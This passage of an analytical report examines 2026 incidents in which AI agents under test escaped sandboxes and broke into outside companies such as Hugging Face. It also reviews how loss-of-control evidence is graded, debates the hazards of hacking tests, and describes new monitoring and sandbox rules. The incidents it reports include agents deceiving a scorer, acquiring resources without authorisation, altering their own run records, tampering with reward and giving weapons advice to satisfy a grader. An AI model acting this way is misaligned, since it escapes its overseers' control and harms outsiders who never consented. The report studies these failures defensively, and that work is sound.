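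Their optimism is less well supported. They argue that the incidents suggest dangerous behaviour will become visible early, because these agents attracted wide attention while they were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. But the agents were trying to deceive a scorer and hardly tried to hide from people, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how well they could hide from people. Some of their activity also went unreported for a long time. In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki for two months, and six research groups said that agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

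METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave evidence to the senators. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers how to anticipate such incidents better. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports Painter saying that agents now work so fast and produce so much that people often can't supervise them in detail, which leaves companies using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about models' capabilities, how well safeguards work, and unwanted behaviour by agents. Outsiders now mostly see only the capability results.

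### Which degree of loss of control this was

OpenAI's agents operated outside effective human control for about twelve days in July. This does not count as loss of control because regaining control was not difficult enough. OpenAI shut the agents down within days of discovering what they were doing. The other cases were further from loss of control because the testers could end the runs as soon as they noticed a problem.

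On the scale of Stix and colleagues, the Hugging Face attack was probably a deviation, the lowest degree, because the damage was almost certainly far below their upper limit for that category. The fit is imperfect because the attack was not easy or cheap to stop: OpenAI needed a company-wide response and had to rebuild a cluster of machines. IST placed the attack at Level 2 of its own scale and identified it as a clear case of an agent acquiring resources without authorisation. A bill in the US Congress would set a much lower threshold, defining a "loss-of-control scenario" as a risky action by a model that its developer did not intend, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors. The OpenAI and Anthropic breaches would easily meet that definition.

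The agents had administrator access to parts of two companies' systems and could send commands to machines they had taken over, which gave them some of the means for something more serious. But they were doing this to pass a test, so they had little reason to continue after it ended. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could switch them off and restrict access to their weights, which it could not have done with an openly available model such as Qwen.

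## What evidence reviews and risk frameworks infer from these tests

Regulators and developers have to decide how seriously to take loss of control long before anyone has good records of real incidents, so they rely partly on reviewers who assess the combined results of existing tests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that theorists associate with loss of control. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability, and it means that some studies support the concern but have notable weaknesses.

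Uuk and colleagues count control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. This definition is loose because the developers might regain control. But the review covers only one way of losing it, in which a system resists people because staying switched on, gaining resources and avoiding interference would help it reach almost any goal. It leaves out cases where people gradually hand decisions over to AI.

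### How ratings become verdicts

Of the eight properties, autonomous replication, persuasion, self-preservation and strategic deception are familiar. The other four are agency (making and carrying out plans without help), reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training) and situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested).

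Three of the authors rated each study on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether the test measures the property at all. A model that seems to recognise a test may only remember the questions from its training data.
- Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. An experiment on persuading people under time pressure covers only a small part of persuasion.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

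Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", decided by majority. A study with any "insufficient" rating got the verdict "speculative", whatever its result. A study with at least two "reasonable" ratings and no "insufficient" one counted as making the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on its result. The remaining studies got "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

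The review, for instance, assessed Palisade's chess experiment as evidence of reward hacking. The raters had doubts about its prompts and about how precisely it defined the property. They settled on "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the other two criteria, so the verdict was "weakly plausible". One of the three raters had found the construct validity insufficient. If a second rater had agreed, the verdict would have been "speculative".

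The overall verdict for each property generally follows the direction most of the evidence supports. If the studies are weak and evenly split, the verdict is "speculative". Uuk and colleagues also estimated how much each verdict would change if the raters were stricter or more generous.

| Property | Studies for / against | Verdict | With stricter / more generous ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / highly plausible |
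| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
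| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible / weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible / highly plausible |

Some studies appear under several properties, which makes 25 assessments and 75 ratings in all. The three raters were unanimous on 45 of the 75. A common way to judge such agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

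κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On average, two raters agreed 72.9% of the time. But 79% of individual ratings were "caution", so raters would have agreed about 64.2% of the time if they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random. Kappa is therefore (0.729 − 0.642) / (1 − 0.642), or about 0.24, which is only fair agreement. Uuk and colleagues also report a score of 0.67 on a measure designed for such lopsided ratings. The raters evidently agreed that most of this research calls for caution, but were much less consistent about which studies were better or worse than the rest. The verdicts are therefore more useful for describing the whole field than for ranking the eight properties.

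### What the verdicts leave out

No study got a "reasonable" rating for external validity. Uuk and colleagues suggest that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because researchers can't responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads. A weak grade may therefore reflect the limits of safe research more than any lack of ability in the models. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face accidentally provided some of the missing realism, but it happened after the search for studies ended in August 2025.

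Under the review's rules, though, two "reasonable" ratings are enough for the top grade, so the supporting studies could have earned it without better external validity. Seven of the 25 assessments had a "reasonable" rating for construct validity, but only one had a "reasonable" rating for content validity. Better coverage of each property would therefore have raised some of the grades, even if every experiment had stayed in the laboratory.

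The exception, a study in which models failed tests of situational awareness, was the only one to reach either of the top grades. It is the main reason for the "weakly implausible" verdict on that property, which is hard to reconcile with what other researchers have since observed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and GPT-6 Astra often did so in Apollo Research's tests. The disagreement is partly about what counts as situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues want evidence that a model knows about itself and acts on that knowledge, but a model could spot a test merely by recognising a familiar pattern. Whether or not the model meets their standard, the test result is misleading if spotting the test changes how the model behaves.

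The "speculative" verdict on replication comes from two studies with sound construct validity whose findings seem to conflict. Fudan University's second experiment found that some models could copy themselves to another machine, while AISI's RepliBench found that models still fell short of full replication. The findings are compatible because only RepliBench tested whether models could obtain computers and keep their access to them. The uncertainty is therefore about the steps before and after the copying, though the word "speculative" alone might lead readers to think that nobody knows whether models can copy themselves.

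Palisade's 2026 replication study came too late for the review. If the raters had included it and given it no "insufficient" ratings, the count would have been two studies for replication and one against, and the verdict would probably have been "weakly plausible". Because one more study could change the verdict, it should not carry much weight in a decision about current models.

All the systems in the review date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues describe them as one generation behind the best models, but results from AISI's cyber ranges show how much hacking ability has grown since. Uuk and colleagues therefore call their assessment a baseline for monitoring and warn against treating it as an upper limit on the risk.

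The review also doesn't combine the eight verdicts into an estimate for loss of control as a whole, because nobody has a tested account of how the properties interact. Its overall grade of "weakly plausible" is the highest that any property received. This choice is debatable because the theories behind the review treat these properties as necessary for loss of control. If a system needed all of them, the risk could be no higher than the probability of the least likely one. On that view, the doubts about replication and situational awareness should count for more. The grades can't resolve this question because they measure the quality of the evidence, not how likely a model is to have each property.

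Criterion validity, which includes predictive validity, is whether a test's results agree with an accepted standard. Uuk and colleagues left out this fourth kind of validity because no accepted standard exists for any of the eight properties. This is the most important omission for hacking tests, because a study could have earned three "reasonable" ratings without anyone knowing whether its scores predict a loss of control. Huang and colleagues' LoC score attempts to fill that gap by using simulated failures as the standard.

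Uuk and colleagues make the modest recommendation that regulators keep funding better tests and monitoring, without dismissing the risk or diverting resources from dangers with stronger evidence. They also argue against demanding the same standard of proof for every risk, because loss of control has a more complicated chain of causes than most risks and will tend to look less well supported even if it is equally dangerous. This argument is reasonable, but it could also excuse weak evidence indefinitely. It would be easier to accept if someone specified in advance which results would lower the concern.

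### Where hacking skill fits in

Offensive cyber skill is not one of the eight properties. Uuk and colleagues took their list from theoretical work on how AI systems might seek power, and they discuss hacking mainly as a form of misuse. Where they connect it with loss of control, they describe an uncontrolled system making cyberattacks possible, rather than hacking skill leading to loss of control. They acknowledge that the tests they reviewed take little account of supporting skills such as running code and using tools, which could make the eight properties more dangerous in combination.

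The researchers who collected this evidence on loss of control saw no need for a separate category for the tests that Palisade treats as an early warning. This omission doesn't show that hacking is irrelevant, since the review never tested that. The replication category also covers some hacking skill, because an agent may have to break into a machine before it can copy itself there.

Two international reports make the connection more directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts hacking among the ways a system could stop people from regaining control, and in it Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain why the same skill would matter more in some places than in others. They name three features of a system's surroundings:

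- Criticality is the importance of the systems it works with, such as a power grid or a cloud computing platform.
- Access is the set of channels through which it can affect the world, such as the internet or outside software tools.
- Permissions are the actions it has authority to take, such as running code or making payments.

An agent with access to cloud computing can create new machines or copy a model's weights to them, while a customer service chatbot with the same hacking score may have no way to use its skill. A developer could therefore lower the risk from a model that is good at hacking by restricting its permissions, even if its score stays the same.

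Bengio, Clare and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and propensities would grow into a risk of losing control. That conclusion still holds, but some of the reasoning around it is out of date. In February 2026 they wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Since then, GPT-6.2 Astra has worked through AISI's hardest range for about 15 hours in a typical run, building its own tools. This falls far short of the sustained operation against determined opponents that loss of control would require, but agents' limited endurance is now a weaker reason for reassurance than it was.

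Since 2025, the *Singapore Consensus* has listed cyberattacks among the capabilities that undermine control. Its July 2026 edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Palisade's claim than any other review. It recommends continuous study of models with the strongest hacking skills, such as Claude Mythos, in case they could power agents that operate in cyberspace without human help. It cites projects in which agents have already earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and describes fears among scientists that some systems may become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

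But the *Singapore Consensus* is less independent of Palisade than it looks. It cites Palisade's experiments on replication and shutdown as examples of progress, and its contributors include a Palisade researcher and one of the Fudan scientists who tested replication. Neither could have dictated the result, since the document has more than 100 contributors, but people who cite it in support of such tests are partly citing the testers' own work.

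The two international reports also do not provide independent findings on whether current systems are capable enough. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that current systems are not, but they cite the *International AI Safety Report* for this, so the judgement is older than its July date suggests. They regard this area as more prediction than science, and they treat each result on replication or shutdown as specific to the model, tools, task and budget.

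### Rules that keep the two risks apart

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI lists loss of control and cyber offence as two of the four systemic risks that developers must assess and reduce. Separating them makes sense for misuse, where the danger comes from a person with a harmful purpose, and Uuk and colleagues recommend keeping the two kinds of analysis separate. They also point out that some abilities matter to both, so the same test of replication or persuasion can be used in both assessments.

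A strict division between misuse and loss of control could miss cases that involve both. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, they used hacking skill for a purpose that nobody had given them. An assessment of cyber offence limited to human attackers would miss this case, as would an assessment of loss of control that covers deception and self-preservation but not the model's ability to defeat its sandbox. Developers can avoid this gap by using the hacking results in both assessments, provided they use them to judge how much the model adds to what an attacker can already do when assessing misuse, and which of their own barriers it could break when assessing loss of control.

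Companies' own thresholds for hacking are mainly based on what a model can do. By July 2026, some developers had reported that their tests no longer ruled out a "high" level of cyber risk, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues. A model reaches that level if it can automate an attack from start to finish, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. Neither condition depends on whether the model would do so without permission.

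Crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards, but some safeguards restrain only customers. Filters on a public product don't restrain an agent that the developer runs internally with the filters off, as OpenAI did in July. A "high" rating would help more with loss of control if it also required stronger sandboxes, monitoring and limits on internal agents' permissions. Companies can also move the thresholds. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that some have revised their safety frameworks after a model crossed an existing threshold.

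Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows the same division, with separate sections on loss of control and cyber offence in its safety chapter, alongside those on biological and chemical weapons. Beam is a large open-weight model for coding and agent work. The outside tests before its release included Irregular's evaluation of cyber offence and a reward-hacking test by another firm, Gray Swan, so Reflection AI did not rely on cyber results alone.

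Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures concern misuse because they measure how the model responds when a person asks for something harmful. They provide little evidence about what an agent would do on its own initiative in a long task. They are also weaker evidence about misuse than they would be for a closed model, since people who download an open model can retrain it to stop refusing.

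Open weights are also a reason to read the two assessments together. Unlike OpenAI, which could switch off its own agents in July, Reflection AI can't switch off copies of Beam on other people's machines. If one of those copies acted against its operator, the difficulty of containing it would depend largely on its hacking skill. A cyber score is therefore more relevant to loss of control for an open model than for an equally skilled closed one.

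### Combining ability with other signs

Other frameworks combine different kinds of evidence. METR's risk report from early 2026 groups them under means, motive and opportunity, and a hacking score belongs only under means.

IST borrows a method called indications and warning from intelligence agencies. Analysts list in advance the signs that ought to precede a threat, called indicators, then watch for documented cases of them, called indications. For an invasion, field hospitals near the border might be an indicator, and a satellite photograph of a new hospital there would be an indication. Hacking skill is more like the size of the neighbour's army, which matters but may have been the same for years, so it gives little warning of an invasion.

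IST proposes seven indicators, all of them kinds of behaviour:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended
- manipulation, which includes working with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised resource acquisition
- goal misgeneralisation
- drift, in which a model gradually loses its good behaviour after release

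The list of indications does not include hacking skill, so a record score on a cyber range would not count. Hacking without permission can count, because the list includes unauthorised resource acquisition, which covers gaining higher permissions and taking data. Even a clumsy break-in would be an indication if nobody had asked for it.

The indications then determine a level on IST's scale, which runs from 0, where nobody has seen any of the behaviours, to 5, a fundamental breakdown of control. At Level 1 the behaviours have appeared only in research, and at Level 2 they have appeared in isolated incidents in real use. IST describes Level 4 as widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.

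The Hugging Face attack shows how much judgement the scale requires. In August 2026, a month after the attack, IST placed it at Level 2 in a separate publication, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The attack began in a controlled evaluation, which sounds like Level 1, but it reached another company's working systems. It also fits much of Level 4. The agents acquired resources without permission, cooperated to get around restrictions and planned to fool a scorer, which arguably counts as three indicators in one case. Some altered the records of their own runs, and the attack did measurable harm. Such incidents were not yet widespread, so the attack qualifies for Level 4 only if the level doesn't require all four of its parts. Because two careful analysts could assign different levels to the same facts, researchers would have to settle how the scale's conditions combine before using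 it as an outcome measure.

IST also sets a lower bar for evidence than Uuk and colleagues do. It reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and real use. Its examples range from models that circumvent shutdown to models that write working but insecure code, which could be ordinary unreliability. A low bar is defensible for a warning system because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed threat. But many weak indications could raise the warning level even if loss of control has not become much more likely. Analysts could reduce this problem by rating the validity of each indication, as Uuk and colleagues did for whole studies, before counting it.

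IST argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. Its warning levels don't show whether the chance is 5%, or how much it rises from one level to the next. They are more useful for agreeing in advance how to respond to particular kinds of evidence. That use depends on loss of control developing in stages, and IST does expect it to be gradual. But the July attack went from the first message board post to a break-in at another company in about three days, so an organisation that reviews its warning level every month could miss several stages between reviews.

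## Whether the research is itself a hazard

The attack on Hugging Face began as a safety test. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the other break-ins by AI agents that came to light in the following weeks did too. Tests meant to warn of a loss of control had become the main known setting in which agents attacked outsiders without being asked to. Critics also say that this research helps attackers, that it resembles some of the riskiest work in virology, and that its more alarming results mislead the public.

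### Tests that cause the harm they look for

Hacking tests put agents in conditions that make unauthorised action more likely. OpenAI says the test behind the July attack prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation and runs without the filters OpenAI uses in its products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Testers also run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to occur.

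In a number of runs of AISI's July test, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its limits. The prompt can't fully explain why the agent acted against outsiders, because it also did so in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The most serious attempt, to get malicious code into a public software project, failed because a maintainer rejected the code. The outsiders had not agreed to take part in a test, and AISI admits that in several cases the safety margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

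The best reply is that a test reveals abilities and tendencies the model already has, which people would otherwise discover later and with less warning. Good evidence supports this. OpenAI's agents first attacked the package server during ordinary training, while trying to complete a spreadsheet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access while it built new tests. Transformer adds that some customers, and the developers' own staff, can use models without the usual filters.

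This justifies testing, but not leaving the agents a way out. The Stack quotes an outside expert, Keirstead, who asked why OpenAI's sandbox had any route to the internet. He says high-security tests normally put the sandbox behind a hardware data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. An agent that needed software would ask a person or another agent outside, who would put the software where the first agent could read it but not change it. OpenAI says in its technical report that its controls balanced security with usefulness, since some tasks required browsing or installing software. Keirstead's arrangement would have been slower, but it suggests OpenAI could have kept much of that usefulness at lower risk.

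*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of how testers contain such systems, treats the test environment as part of the security boundary. On this view, a tester who reports the model's score without describing the environment has left out an important part of the experiment.

### What published tests give to attackers

A benchmark built to measure dangerous hacking ability can also help someone produce it. Hacking tests are easy to mark, which makes them useful for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) recommends using cyber ranges for RL and collecting records of successful attacks as training material.

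ExploitGym's users include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Z.AI, according to Doan and Anderson's *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether any of them also trained on it.

Copies of a benchmark can also be hazardous themselves because they deliberately contain vulnerable software. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents got into a customer's sandbox at Modal, a cloud company, and used it to help carry out exploits. The customer's account reportedly held something associated with CyberGym, the older benchmark from the same researchers. Jingxuan He, one of those researchers, told Doan and Anderson that he didn't know who had set up this copy, but that anyone on the internet could reach it.

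Supporters of publication reply that attackers don't need the benchmarks. Zhuo and colleagues argue that a model can work out an attack from its general understanding of code, so removing examples of attacks from its training data doesn't remove the ability. Restrictions can also hurt people defending against attacks. Siddik reports that when Hugging Face's staff investigated the July attack, commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands and code because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from a criminal. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

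Dozens of security leaders had made a similar complaint a month earlier, after the US government cracked down on Anthropic. They warned that the government might weaken American defences while trying to prevent an AI hacking crisis (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

These replies are mostly about who can use the models, so they only partly answer a complaint about publishing tests. The risk from publishing depends on what testers release. An attacker learns little more from a score than which model to use. A working environment with automatic marking is more useful to an attacker, and a large set of successful attack records could be used almost as is for training. Testers could publish the scores and methods while sharing the environments and records only with people they have vetted, but then fewer outsiders could repeat the test or find mistakes in its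 marking.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen's genome to add a function, so that scientists can study how the pathogen works and develop vaccines. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, describe both it and its counterpart, loss-of-function research, as valuable. The controversy concerns a few functions, such as how easily a pathogen spreads or which species it can infect. Hardly anybody worries about giving a bacterium the ability to make insulin. The term became widely known through two experiments that made bird flu more transmissible, according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024).

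*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term "gain of function" for research that intentionally trains an AI system to be harmful to learn its limits. It says researchers might find abilities much worse than they expected, and concludes that such work may be prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight and responsible sharing of information.

Hacking tests resemble research that alters viruses in some ways. Researchers in both fields handle something dangerous in order to understand it, and an accident can hurt people who never accepted the risk. Both rely on containment that may be weaker than they think. OpenAI described its test environment as highly isolated even when it announced the breach. The benefits are also uncertain in both fields. Undark questions whether altering viruses helps scientists anticipate which natural ones will become dangerous, and a similar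 question is whether a hacking score predicts loss of control.

The comparison between testing AI models and making a flu strain more transmissible fails when testers only measure what a finished model can do. The virologist creates a danger that didn't exist before, whereas running a model leaves its weights unchanged, and cancelling the test would leave it just as capable. An escaped virus also reproduces without help, but OpenAI could switch off its agents because they were running on its own computers.

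But some safety research does change the model:

| Activity | What changes | Resemblance to gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|
| Running a finished model with its filters off | What the model's output can reach | Weak |
| Adding tools, time and scaffolding | What the agent as a whole can do | Partial |
| Training a model on successful attacks to bring out hidden skill | The model's ability, or at least how much of it shows | Strong |
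| Training a model in ways likely to make it misbehave | The model's inclinations | Strong |
| Training an agent to discover unknown flaws | The model's ability | Strong |

Goemans and colleagues recommend training a model on successful attacks to check whether a low score understates its real skill. This is one of the better ways to make a hacking test trustworthy, but it is also one of the closest to gain-of-function research.

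Anthropic deliberately changed the inclinations of an Opus-class model by training it on 80 real training environments that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. It then put the model in simulated versions of the summer's incidents, with another AI model making up the results of every command. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, to give advice on making biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

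This experiment gives much better evidence about causes than a comparison of Astra with Sol, because Anthropic could compare one model before and after a known change. The simulation kept the model away from real targets. The remaining hazard is that somebody could steal the trained model or connect it to real tools.

However, most new hacking ability comes from ordinary commercial training, which hardly anyone calls gain-of-function research. OpenAI trained the internal agents that started the July message board while an earlier board and a route to the internet were available by mistake. The agents may have learned then that message boards and routes to the internet were worth looking for, in which case OpenAI added a dangerous function without intending to run an experiment.

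US policy on virology is therefore a poor model for regulating AI hacking tests. A 2025 executive order ended federal support for certain gain-of-function research by foreign entities and suspended funding for other dangerous work, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Later policy prohibits federal support for a defined class of dangerous research and sets up risk-based oversight for other work in the life sciences. A similar ban on funding hacking tests might stop some university researchers without affecting the companies' own training. The paper's advice on AI in biology is more useful here. It recommends assessing the risks and any safer alternatives before the work begins, and reviewing them as it continues.

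### Building attackers in order to defend

Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to go beyond measuring offensive capabilities and train AI agents to attack. They argue that sophisticated attacks used to require so much skilled labour that criminals concentrated on valuable targets, or used crude tools on everyone else. Agents, they say, make a tailored attack cheap enough to try on thousands of small targets. If one attempt costs $2 and a success brings in $1,000, to take invented figures, the attacker profits at any success rate above 0.2%, so even an unreliable agent is good enough.

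They also think that existing safeguards will fail against such attackers. People can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, or build an attacking agent of their own. Defenders should therefore find out how these attacks would work before criminals do. Zhuo and colleagues propose three safeguards for the agents they want to build:

- Developers would test each version of an agent and assign it to a tier that determines where it may run.
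- The attacking agents would run only in audited cyber ranges, cut off from the public internet, with tamper-evident records of everything they do.
- Defenders would turn the agents' findings into software repairs, tests and separate defensive agents, and release only those.

Zhuo and colleagues consider several objections. Good training data on real attacks is scarce, agents are still poor at using specialist security tools, criminals may not adopt unreliable agents, and AI progress may stall. The researchers reply that criminals have often adopted imperfect tools once these lowered their costs, and that planning on a stall would be risky.

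Containment is a bigger problem for the proposal. Zhuo and colleagues wrote it in February 2026, before agents broke out of OpenAI's sandbox and reached outsiders from other test environments. They reject access controls as a lasting defence because models leak and other people rebuild them, yet they rely on access controls to contain the most dangerous agents. A model confined to a few ranges is easier to guard than one with millions of users, but it is also a more attractive target for theft.

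The case for training models specifically to attack systems has also weakened. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Defenders with access to such a model can learn a good deal by running it in a cyber range without training it further.

The argument is also about criminals seeking profit, so it gives little reason to build attacking agents to study loss of control. The risk of losing control may even be a reason not to build them, because training that rewards an agent for breaking into systems could make it more likely to try to break out of its own. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show this, since it rewarded cheating rather than authorised attacks, but developers ought to check for the effect before training such agents on a large scale.

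### Alarming demonstrations

An accurate demonstration can still mislead. If researchers try 40 situations and a model misbehaves in two, a report on only those two may be correct in every detail, but readers who don't know about the other 38 will think the behaviour is common.

In an online exchange, a critic suggested that Palisade keeps adjusting its experiments until a result looks frightening. The critic reviewed the publications on Palisade's website and found that almost everything from before 2025 was frightening, but hardly any of it concerned autonomous agents. For one project, Palisade fine-tuned an open model to show how bad actors could use it. Another was a browser extension that showed how AI could manipulate people.

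A Palisade staff member, speaking personally, largely accepted this description of the early work. They said Palisade began partly by making "scary demos" and has since concentrated on experiments that illustrate steps in its argument. They also said it publishes interesting or surprising results even if they weaken its case. According to the staff member, the aim isn't to frighten people, and the emotional effect is only a sign that someone has changed their view of what AI can do.

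According to the staff member, one demonstration in Palisade's briefings usually surprises people more than it frightens them. Palisade gives people a simple cipher and a minute or two to think about how to solve it. They then watch DeepSeek's R1 model try one idea after another until it succeeds. An earlier version used graduate-level mathematics and made much less of an impression because the audience couldn't follow the reasoning. After the cipher, people stop objecting that AI can't be creative, though the staff member suspects many would still say it can't if asked.

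The shutdown experiments are a harder case. They came out of a request in an internal memo for demonstrations of instrumental convergence, the theory that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power and avoid interference. The staff member concedes that the result doesn't really demonstrate this, but says Palisade published it because it was surprising. It is honest to admit this, and to admit that the search started from a conclusion Palisade already held. But readers also need to know how the search went, which Palisade could show by reporting how many set-ups it tried and what happened in the ones it dropped.

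### What people would lose without the tests

If the tests stopped, the models would keep the same abilities, but developers would know less about what their sandboxes have to withstand, and defenders would have less time to prepare.

METR provided the strongest example of a useful warning. Before the July attack, its Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the work involved access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Within months, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents were cooperating on a message board that the company's incident managers did not understand. METR had studied the models' alignment and the companies' monitoring as well as capabilities,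 so the credit for its warning belongs more to that combination than to hacking tests.

Anthropic says that its pre-release checks, by contrast, had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in the summer's incidents.

Policymakers also get something concrete to discuss. After the incidents, senators from both parties worked on a bill, and OpenAI said it wanted to work with Congress on national regulation, as Semafor reported. But a real attack prompted this, after years of demonstrations had failed to. It would be wrong to count this political response as a benefit of running tests badly.

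### What testers changed after the summer

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing its records and saw signs that Claude had reached the internet. By 31 August it had resumed its internal tests and those run by outside partners. In the internal tests, a new monitor now looks for escape attempts. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

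Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new rules:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model itself. Testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and then tries to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
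- Testers confirm that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, but "You do not have internet access" is not, because it may turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes outside the limits.

The trial escape is a small version of the hazard it guards against, since testers tell a skilled model to break out. The trial is still sensible because a person is watching and the model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

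OpenAI's changes were broader. It paused RL training of its latest models intended for release for two weeks and restarted its largest held-back run on 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stronger sandboxes and network controls designed so that breaking one part doesn't open a path to the internet. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

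This reverses the default that failed on 27 June, when staff looked into an alert and let the test continue. An hour would also have been short enough to interrupt the July attack, in which agents took nearly 13 hours to expand their access at Hugging Face. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which a smaller laboratory might struggle to afford.

AISI's security team contained the July incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier approved of AISI's lessons and called it a good group.

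Siddik proposes that testers write down in advance which tools, login details and network routes an agent will have, and who is responsible for pausing the test and notifying anyone affected. Disclosure after an accident can also create risks. OpenAI's technical report explains its agents' methods in detail, which helps other companies look for the same weaknesses but could also help an attacker. OpenAI had at least told the maker of the package server about the first flaw within days of finding it.

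Nearly every safeguard makes a test less realistic in some way:

| Safeguard | Cost in realism |
|---|---|
| No internet access | The agent can't look things up or fetch tools, as a real attacker would |
| Simulated targets | The results of commands may be implausible, and the model may notice |
| Explicit limits in the prompt | The test doesn't show what the model does when instructions are vague |
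| Only solvable tasks | Testers don't see how the model reacts when it is stuck |
| A monitor that ends the run | Nobody learns what would have happened next, and false alarms lower the score |
| Filters left on | The score measures the filters as well as the model |

Testers can recover some of the information they lose to safeguards. A local copy of common tools replaces much of what an agent would download. Explicit limits barely affect a test meant to measure skill, because they needn't make the permitted task any harder. Anthropic now tests behaviour under frustration separately before release, using a deliberately broken capture-the-flag challenge with no permitted solution. Leaving the filters on restricts testing the most, since a developer who wants to know what an agent could do inside its own network has to test it without them.

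### When a test is worth its risk

A riskier test is worth running only if the extra information is worth more than the extra danger:

V(risky) − V(safe) > H(risky) − H(safe)

V is the expected benefit of the better decisions that a result makes possible. H is the expected harm, calculated by multiplying the probability of each kind of accident by the damage it would do and adding the results. Nobody can put precise numbers on V or H, but the inequality rules out the common mistake of defending a risky test by its total value when a safer test would have supplied most of that value.

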